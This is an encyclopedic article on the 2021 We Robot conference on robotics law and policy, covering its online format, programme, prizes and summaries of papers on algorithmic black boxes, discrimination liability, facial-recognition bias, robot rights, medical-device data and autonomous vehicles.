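# We Robot 2021: the tenth conference on robotics law and policy, held online by the University of Miami

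## How the conference was organised and who took part

We Robot is a yearly conference on the law and policy of robots and artificial intelligence. It brings together people who design and build robots, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and its organisers define "robot" broadly enough to include AI software. The University of Miami School of Law hosted the tenth edition online from 23 to 25 September 2021, with a programme centred on fourteen papers.

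Three law professors founded the series: Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami, Ryan Calo, now of the University of Washington, and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa. They wanted lawyers and engineers to think "early and long" about the conflicts that robots would bring, according to Wendy Grossman's *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). Grossman, a journalist, has written about every edition except the one in 2014. Thinking early matters because, as she explains in *Plausible diversions* (2021), the time to shape a technology is before people start to treat its present form as the way things have always been.

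Calo (2011) posted the first call for papers in *We Robot*, inviting industry and practitioners as well as academics. The first meeting took place on 21 and 22 April 2012 at the Miami law school in Coral Gables, Florida. *We Robot 2012 Conference arrives at Miami Law* (University of Miami, 2012) lists topics including criminal responsibility when machines kill and the effect of automated law enforcement on privacy and due process. The first paper on the programme of We Robot (2012) was *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, by the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart. Stanford, Yale, the University of Washington and the University of Ottawa hosted later editions, with returns to Miami in between.

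The conference met again in 2022 and 2023. It skipped 2024 to move from September back to its original month, April, and resumed in Windsor, Ontario, in 2025, with a 2026 edition to follow. Froomkin, Calo and Kristen Thomasen edited *Robot Law: Volume II*, which draws mostly on We Robot contributors (University of Miami, *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law*, 2025).

### Planning the 2021 edition

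Froomkin first planned the tenth edition for 8 to 10 April 2021. He advertised on his blog for law students to help run it at 13 dollars an hour, and told them the conference might be "live, virtual, or both". In September 2020 We Robot (2020) announced new dates, 23 to 25 September 2021, and said the organisers were preparing a virtual backup.

The call for papers that We Robot (2020) issued on 18 November 2020 still described an in-person event with a virtual option. Authors had to submit an anonymous abstract of 500 to 1,000 words with up to six key references, and a separate sheet giving each contributor's job title but not their name. The organisers said they wanted the titles because purely blind submissions in earlier years had left them unable to tell whether the proposers had the experience for an ambitious project, or even whether a proposal came from one person or a group. The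 call particularly encouraged co-authors from different fields.

The organisers extended the deadline from 1 February 2021 to 8 February because, they said, everything was harder to get done under COVID. On 29 March Froomkin published the list of fourteen accepted papers. The review had been double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identity. Less than 15% of submissions were accepted, which implies more than ninety proposals.

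Several papers changed between March and September. Marc Canellas's *Discrimination as a Cybernetic System Accident* became *Anti-Discrimination Law's Cybernetic Black Hole*, and Noam Kolt's *Bias in Contract Prediction* became *Predicting Consumer Contracts*. Charlotte Tschider and Krista Kennedy had proposed *Prescribing Discrimination*, but the final programme lists *Prescribing Exploitation*, by Tschider alone. Early announcements therefore do not reliably show what people discussed in September.

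The organisers promised to decide by early July whether to hold the conference in person in Florida and, because of the uncertainty, extended the poster deadline from 1 June to 15 July. A later registration notice, kept on We Robot's news page under the heading *Robots in the Ocean* (2021), read "We are on track for a fully in-person conference!" On 16 August, the day the full papers were due, Froomkin announced on behalf of We Robot (2021) that safety concerns had forced the event into "a fully virtual format again", as the 2020 Ottawa edition had also been virtual.

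### How a session worked

At We Robot, unlike at most academic conferences, the audience already knows each paper's argument before the session, and someone other than the author presents the paper. Froomkin kept this format when the event moved online.

1. The authors hand in a full draft about a month ahead, and the organisers post it on the conference website.
2. Everyone who attends reads it beforehand. The organisers "ask (and expect)" this.
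3. A discussant opens the session in place of the authors. The discussant summarises the paper briefly and spends most of the time criticising it, for no more than ten minutes.
4. The authors reply, for no more than five minutes.
5. The audience asks questions, and the discussant moderates.

In a one-hour session, this leaves at least 45 minutes for open discussion. The format requires a firm deadline for authors, since the discussant and audience both need the text. We Robot waived the conference fee for authors who delivered on time. Panels instead grouped three related papers into one session, where the authors themselves spoke briefly before taking questions.

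Papers, posters and demonstrations ran in a single track, so nobody had to choose between two papers at the same hour. For a conference meant to get engineers and lawyers to listen to each other, this is probably as important as the discussant, because parallel tracks would have let each profession keep to its own topics.

The event ran on Whova, a conference platform with a chat function. After the workshop day, We Robot (2021) reported that the back-channel discussion there was "in full form". Moving online removed the limit on attendance and lowered prices. The workshop day cost 25 dollars and the two main days cost 49. Students and Miami faculty paid 25 dollars for all three days, and fee waivers were available for hardship. Practising lawyers could earn 19 Florida continuing-education credits.

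On 19 October the organisers posted recordings of the welcome, every paper session, both panels and the closing session (We Robot, *Recording of #WeRobot 2021 Sessions Now Available*, 2021). Grossman wrote one column on the main conference, *Plausible diversions*, and another on the workshop day, *Is the juice worth the squeeze?* (2021).

### The programme

Froomkin, who chaired the programme committee, opened the main conference on Friday morning with the university's provost, a vice dean of the law school and the mayors of Coral Gables and Miami-Dade County. The table follows the final programme of We Robot (2021). It cuts long titles at the colon and lists times in US Eastern.

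| Session | Paper and authors | Discussant or moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 10:00 am | *The Legal Construction of Black Boxes*, by Kumar, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian | Ryan Calo |
| Fri 11:30 am | *Being "Seen" vs. "Mis-seen"*, by Xiang | Daniel Susser |
| Fri 1:45 pm, Field Robotics Panel | *Robots in the Ocean*, by Brett; *Smart Farming and Governing AI in East Africa*, by de Beer, Foster, Oguamanam, Szilagyi and Wairegi; *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces*, by Grimm and Thomasen | Edward Tunstel (moderator) |
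| Fri 3:45 pm | *Social Robots and Children's Fundamental Rights*, by Charisi, Šabanović, Gasser and Gomez | Veronica Ahumada-Newhart |
| Fri 5:15 pm | *Driving Into the Loop*, by Szilagyi, Millar, Moon and Rismani | Meg Leta Jones |
| Sat 10:00 am | *Debunking Robot Rights*, by Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale | Deb Raji |
| Sat 11:30 am | *Autonomous Vehicle Fleets as Public Infrastructure*, by Gilbert and Dobbe | Madeleine Clare Elish |
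| Sat 1:30 pm | *Predicting Consumer Contracts*, by Kolt | Meg Mitchell |
| Sat 3:00 pm | *Anti-Discrimination Law's Cybernetic Black Hole*, by Canellas | Cynthia Khoo |
| Sat 4:30 pm, Health Robotics Panel | *Somebody That I Used to Know*, by Kubota, Pourebadi, Banh, Kim and Riek; *Diverse Patients' Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Diagnosis*, by Robertson, Woods, Bergstrand, Findley, Balser and Slepian; *Prescribing Exploitation*, by Tschider | Michelle Johnson (moderator) |

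Thirty-eight people wrote the fourteen papers, five of which had a single author. Katie Szilagyi worked on two, one about farming and one about cars.

The discussants came from as many fields as the authors. We Robot introduced most of them in a series of posts, collected under *Madeleine Clare Elish Will Lead Discussion on the Political Implications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Susser is a philosopher, Raji a computer scientist who audits algorithms for bias, and Ahumada-Newhart an education researcher who studies robots that let children take part in school from a distance. Tunstel spent 18 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he worked on planetary rovers. Elish is an anthropologist who, at We Robot 2016, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong. Gilbert and Dobbe use the term in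 the paper she discussed.

Many people appear on the programme in more than one role. Calo led a discussion, ran a mentoring session and sat on the prize committee, and AJung Moon co-wrote a paper and two posters. The organisers can reasonably say they have built a community with a common vocabulary. The community is also fairly small, and some of the people who judged and criticised the work had known each other for a decade.

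### Workshops, demonstrations and posters

Thursday had no papers and was meant to give newcomers enough engineering and law to follow the next two days. We Robot's *#WeRobot Features Workshops Today* describes the organisers' plan for each session. Smart and Cindy Grimm, roboticists at Oregon State University, began with what robots can and cannot do. They described machine learning as "just a glorified spreadsheet" and said that robots do not fail in the way people do. That difference poses a difficulty for the law, which tends to measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. They closed by asking what a "reasonable good-faith effort" would mean for a robotic system already in use. After lunch, Thomasen, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog had participants work on a hypothetical law for delivery robots. A break followed with three parallel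 mentoring sessions, which were new that year and included one for people attending We Robot for the first time.

The afternoon panel marked the centenary of *R.U.R.* (*Rossumovi Univerzální Roboti*, or Rossum's Universal Robots), the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot" and the story of robots rising against their makers. It was published in 1920 and first staged in 1921. The speakers were Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has written about robotics through science fiction, Jeremy Brett, who curates a large science fiction collection, and Joanne Pransky, who calls herself a robotic psychiatrist. They set out to ask whether *R.U.R.* is a dated play whose memes caught on by luck or a hit that shaped public opinion about policy, and whether it is still relevant to debates about universal basic income and robots replacing workers. The day ended with a robot trivia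 contest.

The three demonstrations filled breaks between papers on the two main days. Attendees could watch a recording in advance and then ask the presenter questions live. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, demonstrated GPT-3, a language model (an AI system trained to predict the next word of a text) that OpenAI had released the year before. We Robot's *Miles Brundage Will Answer Questions on the Societal Implications* advertised an interactive look at the model's performance and a discussion of disinformation, bias, privacy and possibly legal remedies, such as bot disclosure laws, which require software to reveal that it is not a person. Brundage took questions on Friday morning and Saturday afternoon. This was more than a year before ChatGPT, and it may well have been the first close look at such a system for some of the lawyers present.

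Daniella DiPaola of the MIT Media Lab showed what fifth-grade pupils had made in a course on designing how robots interact with people. Jean Duteau, chief executive of Robot World, presented service robots that customers could already use.

Ten posters gave researchers a place for unfinished work. Their authors introduced them in short videos on Friday at midday and answered questions that evening at a virtual reception ("Drinks, alas, are on you", the programme noted). The summaries from We Robot show how far the subjects ranged:

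- Maria P. Angel planned to trace how American legal scholars' idea of privacy had changed over 30 years, using documents from the Privacy Law Scholars Conferences.
- Shalaleh Rismani and Moon adapted failure mode and effect analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system can fail and what follows from each, so that developers could use it to find social and ethical failures in AI systems.
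- Beatrice Panattoni sorted "AI crimes" into those where a criminal uses an AI system as a tool, those where the system is the target, and those that arise from behaviour nobody programmed. In the last group she asked whether criminal law still has a role at all.
- Catherine McWhorter studied "vicbots", humanlike robots that plead for harm to stop, and whether mistreating them dulls a person's empathy for other people.
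- Jimin Rhim, Cheng Lin and Moon proposed a design competition around problems such as a teenager who tells a household robot to fetch alcohol.

### Prizes

Kate Darling chaired the prize committee, with Calo and Meredith Broussard as members. Canellas won Best Paper and 1,000 dollars for *Anti-Discrimination Law's Cybernetic Black Hole*. Annie Brett's *Robots in the Ocean* won the Ian R. Kerr Robotnik Memorial Award for an Emerging Scholar, which commemorates the conference's co-founder, who died in 2019. She received 500 dollars and travel support for the next We Robot. Angel's history of privacy scholarship won the 500-dollar prize for best poster; Calo recused himself from that decision.

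## Papers that argue from law and philosophy

Five of the fourteen papers rest on legal or philosophical argument. Two of them start from a common complaint about AI in court, that an injured person cannot show what went wrong because the system is a black box: people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Kumar, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian want judges to ask who decided what the black box includes, and why. Canellas wants judges to look at the results and hold the organisation responsible for them.

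### Who draws the black box

Programmers deliberately make black boxes through abstraction, which means describing a component entirely by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. In *The Legal Construction of Black Boxes*, Kumar, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2021) argued that this common engineering practice has legal consequences. Ryan Calo led the discussion of the paper at We Robot. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024), a law review article by the same three authors, develops the argument at length through a series of worked examples.

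The paper's smallest example is a program that squares whole numbers. One programmer might write it to multiply the number by itself, and another might have it add up copies of the number, ignoring any minus sign. The user gets the same answer either way and doesn't need to know which method the program uses. Likewise, the second method relies on a smaller program that removes minus signs, and the person who wrote that program need not know that anybody would use it for squaring.

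Where designers put the edges of a machine matters to lawyers because it affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a coffee maker takes in water and beans and produces a cup of coffee. If the coffee is bad because the heating element is weak, the manufacturer is to blame, but if the water was foul, the user is. *Plausible diversions*, Grossman's column on the conference, gives the example of poisoned water and ground acorns, where nobody can blame the manufacturer for an undrinkable cup. But the designers could have put the edges elsewhere. A machine without a grinder makes the user responsible for the grind. If the machine accepts only filtered water, the user is responsible for bad-tasting tap water, but if it accepts "water", the manufacturer is.

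From here the argument runs in five steps.

1. Every boundary is a choice, and designers could usually have defended a different one.
2. The choice divides up responsibility. What happens inside the box is the developer's business and what happens outside is the user's.
3. Developers choose with efficiency, reuse, cost and marketing in mind. They are not trying to settle who should pay for an injury.
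4. Once a technology is familiar, people forget that anyone chose. Scholars of science and technology call this "blackboxing", a term the authors take from Bruno Latour.
5. A judge who takes the finished product as given has therefore accepted the developer's division of responsibility without examining it, and dividing responsibility is the judge's job.

Facial recognition shows how people forget that designers choose where to draw a technology's boundaries. An amusement park, a bank and an airport might all match faces against a database, and most people would call this one technology with three uses. They would think of three products if designers had drawn the boundary around each use, including its lighting, its tolerance for hats and its fallback when a match fails. Selbst and colleagues point out that people think of Microsoft Word and the programming editor Visual Studio Code as different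 things, even though the two have much in common.

In the example with the highest stakes, a developer trains tumour-detection software on evenly lit medical images. A doctor uses it on an image taken with a bright light in the room, the software misses a cancer, and the patient dies. If the developer specified "evenly lit images" as the input, the doctor was responsible for the lighting. If the developer specified only "images", the doctor had no reason to think about lighting. The authors want a court to look beyond the specification and ask, for instance, whether a hospital could take better pictures more cheaply than a developer could prepare for every kind of light. They accept that the doctor may still win, but insist that the court decide the question.

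In discrimination law, the boundary can decide a case. American law recognises "disparate treatment", which usually means intentional discrimination, and "disparate impact", which concerns practices that harm a protected group more than others. In an impact claim, the worker first shows the unequal effect, and the employer answers that the practice serves a business need. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. When the practice is a hiring tool bought off the shelf, the obvious alternative is the same tool with its bias reduced. If the court regards the tool as a fixed object, the worker can't propose that alternative and has to find a rival product that works as well and discriminates less. Few vendors sell hiring tools, and they do not regularly test them for discrimination or publish audits.

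The authors imagine a vendor with two products, one called "Los Angeles" and one called "Salt Lake City". If an employer in Los Angeles bought the Salt Lake City version because it was cheaper, and said the two were basically the same, the employer would have to prove it. They argue that a court may therefore sometimes ask the same of an employer who bought a single "hiring algorithm" built without regard to the local population.

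The obvious worry is whether judges can do this work. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a secret commercial risk score in sentencing as long as it was not the deciding factor, and showed no interest in how the company had built it. The court reasoned that the secrecy was acceptable because the sentencing court had not seen the design either. Selbst and colleagues reply that judges have no choice, since technology now turns up in every kind of case, and that they already examine design when the law clearly requires it. In lawsuits over defective products, for example, courts routinely ask whether the maker could reasonably have designed the product differently.

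That answers the charge of incapacity better than the problem of evidence. The authors say that litigants can question the designers and obtain their documents, but that designers often do not record these choices. In a product case the manufacturer is at least a party to the suit, while a worker suing an employer may never get evidence from the company that wrote the software.

Public records can fill some of the gap. The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or face a new charge before trial. Courts worry about defendants who flee, but many people miss court dates by mistake, and text-message reminders help more of them appear. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado found that the researchers who checked the tool could have separated missed dates that led to a penalty from those that did not, but chose to predict both together. It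 argued that courts should not use the tool. The authors want judges to make this kind of criticism, and the advocacy group was able to do so by reading a published study.

The emphasis changed between the two versions. In 2021 Kumar and colleagues said courts could redraw lines of responsibility "without necessarily interrogating the interior of the black box itself". In the later version's title, they said courts must interrogate machine learning. The 2021 position requires less of judges and is probably easier to put into practice.

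### Liability when people and machines decide together

Canellas (2021), in *Anti-Discrimination Law's Cybernetic Black Hole*, has less faith in existing law. He mainly criticizes Title VII, the federal statute against employment discrimination. According to his conference abstract, the law rests on the assumptions that discrimination has a single source which someone can identify and fix, and that this source is either a person with bad motives or a machine with a biased algorithm.

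Engineers call people and machines working together a "cybernetic system." Canellas argues that many changing factors in such a system depend on one another, and that it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a failure. Suppose a recruiter picks from the top of a ranked list, and the ranking software learned from that recruiter's earlier picks. The recruiter can truthfully say that the software chose the order, and the vendor can truthfully say that the recruiter made the decision, so a rejected applicant who has to name one culprit will lose. Canellas calls this gap the black hole.

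It also creates a bad incentive. An employer can lose fewer lawsuits, without discriminating any less, by buying a complex, opaque tool to advise the people who make the decisions, because every added layer makes the applicant's case harder to prove.

After reviewing other proposals, Canellas concludes that neither small changes to the law nor better technology will close the gap. He proposes strict liability, or legal responsibility for a harm without proof of fault or intent. Courts would use the outcomes for protected groups to identify and remedy discrimination. Grossman reports in *Plausible diversions* that Canellas also proposed redefining intentional discrimination during the discussion.

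Cynthia Khoo, who led that discussion, is a digital rights lawyer with long experience before Canada's telecommunications regulator, according to We Robot's *Cynthia Khoo Will Lead Discussion of the Problems With Liability*. She supported the focus on results. In Grossman's account, Khoo said that people don't have to understand how a complex technology works to see that it is reproducing the same problems and long history, especially if they already know the process is rigged.

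Canellas's rule differs from asking judges to examine the box in how it treats a careful employer. An employer might compare several hiring tools with care and buy one that turns out to be less fair than its vendor advertised. Selbst and colleagues would excuse that employer, as long as a court had looked into the matter, while Canellas's rule would hold it liable. Selbst and his co-authors observe that disparate-impact law already begins with something like strict liability, because an unequal effect is enough to start the case, and that the later stages reintroduce the question of responsibility. Canellas would in effect end the case at the first stage.

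The hardest objection to answer in Canellas's proposal is that unequal outcomes have many causes, and some, such as unequal schooling, are far outside the employer's control. An employer who must pay for every disparity has a strong reason to hire by quota, which American courts view with suspicion, or to avoid places where the applicant pool is uneven. One could reply that the employer is better able than a rejected applicant to bear the cost and change the system. That is the usual argument for strict liability, and it is stronger against an employer who picked an opaque tool than against one who simply drew on an unequal labour market.

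Events since 2021 have only partly supported Canellas's account of the law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. The court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, much as Canellas would have predicted. But it let his claim about discriminatory effects go forward, so "no liability" was too strong a description of the law. Canellas's remedy has also become less likely to be adopted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as they could, and that December the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money. Title VII still allows workers to sue over unequal effects.

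### Being seen and being mis-seen

Both liability papers deal with harm after it has happened, while Alice Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, asks what it would take to build a less biased system in the first place. She focuses on computer vision that relies on images of people, from facial recognition to the software self-driving cars use to detect pedestrians, and finds that making it less biased conflicts with protecting privacy. Daniel Susser led the session on her conference paper, and the published article, *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* (2022), gives the fuller argument.

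Such systems tend to make more mistakes about groups that appear less often in their training images. They also pick up misleading patterns. Researchers found that gender classification models were more likely to label a person "female" in a photograph taken indoors, because the training images showed more women indoors. Correcting either fault requires a large, varied and balanced collection of photographs, preferably candid ones. Checking that balance requires someone to record each person's age, skin tone, gender or ancestry. Developers therefore need more data about the people the system serves worst.

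Xiang argues that leaving these people out does not protect them, because they can still be "mis-seen". In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a false match by facial recognition software, which they used even though it was less accurate on darker faces. He spent ten days in jail and paid close to 5,000 dollars for his defence before the case collapsed for lack of evidence.

IBM's experience shows how an attempt to make facial recognition fairer can go wrong. The company built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and was at first praised for the dataset's variety. The pictures' licences covered copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer, but the people pictured had never agreed to help train facial recognition. Lawsuits followed, including against Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset to make their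 own models fairer. IBM ended its facial recognition programme, partly because of the controversy.

Consent is the obvious remedy, but Xiang explains why few developers managed to get it. Vendors quoted her up to 40 dollars per image, and Apple said it had used over a billion images for the face-unlocking system on its phones. People who are paid to photograph themselves also tend to produce stiff, staged pictures. Social media companies avoid both problems because their users upload candid photographs for free, so a strict consent rule may favour the companies that already hold the most data.

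Xiang considers several solutions. Lawmakers could relax privacy rules for images that developers use only to train or test a system, and keep them strict for images that a working system collects. She regards this exception as the option with the greatest drawbacks, because people would lose control over what their faces help to build. A trusted independent body could collect images for everyone, though it would be hard to find one that people trust. The US government's own testing programme, for example, has used police mugshots and pictures of exploited children. Xiang also proposes a right not to be disproportionately mis-seen, which would give developers a legal reason to worry about bias as well as privacy.

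The deepest disagreement is about whether accuracy is the right goal. A camera network that recognises everyone equally well can still be used for surveillance, and it may be harder to oppose once nobody can call it biased. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, whom Grossman cites alongside Xiang, warn that technical fixes for bias can distract from the wider social and economic harms of these systems. Xiang accepts that a ban can resolve the issue for police use of facial recognition. Her case is stronger for cars that must detect every pedestrian, since hardly anyone would prefer to go undetected. But developers often adapt one general model to many purposes, so a person who contributes a photograph for use in cars may also be helping to improve surveillance cameras.

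Xiang later tested how far an image dataset can rely on consent. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) released 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants described themselves, avoiding the usual practice of having strangers guess race or gender from a picture. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, which for the median participant was twelve times the local minimum wage. The team used an image-generating model to paint over bystanders and number plates, then checked every picture by hand. Almost 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with 3% or less, by the paper's estimates, in three widely used datasets.

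Using the collection, Xiang and colleagues found that existing models performed worse on older people, a bias nobody had documented before. This is good evidence that developers can check for bias using only pictures from people who agreed, but it does not show that they can train a system this way. Apple's figure of a billion images is nearly a hundred thousand times the size of the collection, and when the team divided the collection by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together, the median group had nine pictures.

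### The dispute over robot rights

In *Debunking Robot Rights*, Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale argue that it is a mistake to ask whether a robot could have rights, as some philosophers and lawyers do. In the abstract posted by We Robot (2021), they proposed to challenge the question on metaphysical, ethical and legal grounds. They published the final version in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

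Their metaphysical argument is that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. It draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from lived experience, and on work in cognitive science that ties the mind to a living body and its dealings with other people. On this view, people make and use robots in the course of their lives, but a robot has no life of its own that could go well or badly. Talk of robot rights, by contrast, often assumes that a mind is a sort of program that could run on a computer as well as in a brain.

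The ethical argument does not depend on the previous one. Machines already harm people, especially those with little power, for example through surveillance. The authors conclude that ethics should address limits on machines before rights for them. At the session, Grossman reports, Pasquale similarly said that people overemphasise the far future at the expense of decisions they face today. Deb Raji, the discussant, called robot rights a way of absolving people of responsibility.

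Supporters of robot rights often compare them with the extension of human rights to people who once lacked them. Birhane and her co-authors think a better comparison is with corporate rights, which companies have used to weaken protections for workers, consumers and voters. A robot's owner would have to instruct lawyers on its behalf, so a right that formally belonged to the robot would in practice be another asset of the company behind it.

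The philosopher David Gunkel is the best-known defender of the opposite view, which he set out in his book *Robot Rights* (2018). He separates the question of whether robots can have rights from whether they should. He also rejects the assumption that we must establish what a being is like inside before deciding how to treat it. He argues that nobody can inspect another mind directly, and that in practice people give others moral standing through their relationships with them. Rights can also be granted separately, so a legal system could give a robot one narrow protection without giving it a vote.

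Gunkel's argument is strongest against the metaphysical claim, because the law already gives rights to things without minds, such as corporations. But Birhane and her co-authors cite corporations as a warning. The dispute then depends on who would benefit from robot rights, and on that question Birhane and her co-authors have the stronger case, at least for robots like those of 2021. If relationships are enough to confer standing, a company can create it by designing a robot that people grow fond of. The legal argument would need revision if there were good evidence that some machine could suffer, since an owner's misuse of a right does not show that the machine has no claim to it.

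### Patients who cannot refuse

Charlotte Tschider's *Prescribing Exploitation*, which the *Maryland Law Review* published in 2023, is about people who depend on connected medical devices that use AI. Such a device may need a constant stream of intimate data to work. The patient usually lacks the expertise to judge the device, may have no comparable option without AI, and may be too ill to go without. Tschider argues that under these conditions a company's use of patient data can become exploitation that the law should prevent, even if the patient has signed a consent form. She proposes treating the company as an information fiduciary, with a duty of loyalty to the patient like a doctor's.

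In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main difficulty with such duties for social media companies. Directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who may benefit from using the data. A device maker faces the same conflict, but unlike a social network, it can earn its money by selling the device. Tschider's patients also complicate Xiang's hopes for consent, because they may lose their treatment if they withdraw data from an implanted device, while a volunteer who sells a photograph can withdraw it and lose nothing.

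## Papers that reason from robots already in use

Five of the papers start from machines that companies, governments and charities were putting on roads, at sea, on farms and on sidewalks, and examine how those machines affect the people and places around them. Nobody asks pedestrians, for example, whether they agree to share a street with driverless cars, whereas the patients in Tschider's paper at least sign a form before a device starts collecting their data.

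### Who makes way for driverless cars

In *Autonomous Vehicle Fleets as Public Infrastructure*, Dobbe and Gilbert (2021) asked how whole fleets of self-driving cars would change the streets. Debates about the ethics of these cars often focus instead on whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everybody. That question comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Madeleine Clare Elish led the discussion of the paper.

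In *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021), the doctoral dissertation he finished that summer, Gilbert argues that the trolley problem is a poor starting point for designing a transport system. People drive to get to work, to the shops or to their friends, and a road where a driver has to choose whom to kill has already failed to serve that purpose. Planners can also prevent the dilemma from arising. Gilbert says that China and Germany are building highways and city grids on which automated vehicles would not meet other traffic in dangerous ways. The drawback is that some people would have to stay off those roads.

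Gilbert thinks a fleet of automated vehicles has more in common with a stop sign than with a driver, because it helps make the traffic rules that a driver follows. Its owner decides which districts the cars serve and how they move together. He cites simulations in which automated vehicles could control highway bottlenecks once they made up 10% of traffic, by acting as moving obstacles that other drivers had to adjust to. In one of his examples, the owner of a fleet that has served a suburb safely for years wants to expand downtown, along bus routes that low-income commuters depend on. The fleet's safety record doesn't settle whether the city should agree. Gilbert wants planners and public utilities commissions to set the terms, with public comment, before companies set them by default.

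In the conference paper, Dobbe and Gilbert name three ways in which these vehicles are political:

- **Jaying** means treating some road users as outside what the system has to handle. The word comes from "jaywalking", an offence that lawmakers created once cars had taken over the streets.
- **Wearing** means damaging roads in a predictable way. In *Plausible diversions*, Grossman reports a broader term from the session, "rubblization", for altering the world to assist machines.
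- **Moral crumple zoning** means putting the responsibility for accidents on the people who are most vulnerable.

The last of these builds on Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to reduce the force on the people inside. Likewise, a person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the automated system and the company behind it.

The worked example is a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself at night hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, according to Streetsblog's *If Self-Driving Cars Can’t Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn’t Be on the Roads* (2018). The car had detected her about six seconds before the crash, but the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching television on her phone, according to HRI Podcast's *Autonomous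 Vehicles Future Transportation* (2019).

Federal investigators later found that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had also switched off emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic stops, and relied on Vasquez to brake, although the system did not alert her. On Grossman's account, all three of the paper's ideas apply, because Herzberg was jaywalking, the road already favored cars, and both women took the blame.

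The moral crumple zone theory fits the criminal case well, but it is less able to explain who lost money. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But according to *The Nightmare Scenario*, a blog post about the industry, the backlash hit Uber's self-driving unit hard despite every effort to blame Vasquez. Uber sold the unit in 2020.

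The Tempe crash also fits poorly in a paper about fleets, because it involved one test car with a safety driver who could be blamed. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a roundtable by Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, one rule is that a vehicle isn't autonomous if an occupant or remote monitor can be blamed for a mistake that leads to a crash. Uber's car was not autonomous by that rule. Without a safety driver, people may blame the pedestrian instead. In a 2018 remark quoted by Streetsblog, Andrew Ng, whose venture fund invested in driverless start-ups, described telling people, "Please be lawful and please be considerate".

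The other evidence comes from 50 interviews with AI researchers, policymakers and specialists in human factors (how people work with machines). These people are well placed to explain how companies make design choices. For example, Dobbe and Gilbert describe companies deciding for themselves which streets and conditions their cars count as safe in, without checks by human-factors experts. The interviews can't show how pedestrians behave around a fleet, which could be observed in only a few places in 2021.

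Some urbanists also doubt the comparison with jaywalking. The newsletter Changing Lanes accepts that cars did real damage to cities, but complains that people now apply that story by reflex to any new claim about vehicles. A car that reliably stopped for everybody could give pedestrians back some of what they lost. Gilbert asks, without answering, whether people want cities where they can cross without looking or cities where nobody walks.

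The decision to study fleets has held up well. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) wrote in *Regulating Robotaxis* that "automated vehicle" had become nearly synonymous with "robotaxi", and that Waymo, the American market leader, deployed its vehicles only in fleets. The older debate also continued. After Waymo said it had a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, Wilson (2025) replied in *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* that planners should aim for streets where no car kills anyone.

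### Drivers who have to supervise their cars

*Driving Into the Loop*, by Szilagyi, Millar and colleagues (2021), examined driver-assistance systems such as emergency braking, blind-spot warnings, automated parking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Nearly 93% of new cars sold in the United States have at least one such system, according to *Driving Uncertainty*, a post on the blog of MTLR, a Michigan law review. These systems are at Level 1 or 2 on the engineering body SAE's scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), where the driver must pay full attention throughout. Meg Leta Jones led the discussion of the paper.

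Szilagyi and colleagues argue that automation gives the driver a second job, while regulators tend to assume that it makes driving safer by removing human errors. Robotics scholars distinguish a person "in the loop", who takes part in each action, from one "on the loop", who watches the machine and steps in when needed. A driver using cruise control is in the loop for steering and on the loop for speed. This division differs between manufacturers, so it may change when the driver rents a car. No licensing test checks whether drivers understand the division, and the law still treats them as fully in control.

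The paper's main concern is automation bias, people's tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants. A driver may change lanes without looking because no warning light came on, or brake hard because of a false alarm. A better system can make this worse. If cruise control failed every day, drivers would watch it closely, but if it failed once a year, they would get used to looking away. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes, although it told drivers to keep them there. The Next Web (2020) reported evidence that drivers also misuse these systems because they don't know what the systems can do.

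Better training and licensing should help with ignorance but may do much less about boredom. Vasquez was a paid test operator whose job was to watch the road, and she still looked away. According to HRI Podcast, some researchers have concluded that nobody can expect a driver to take over in a dangerous situation at short notice. If they are right, the remedy is to change the car's design, and responsibility should shift towards its maker.

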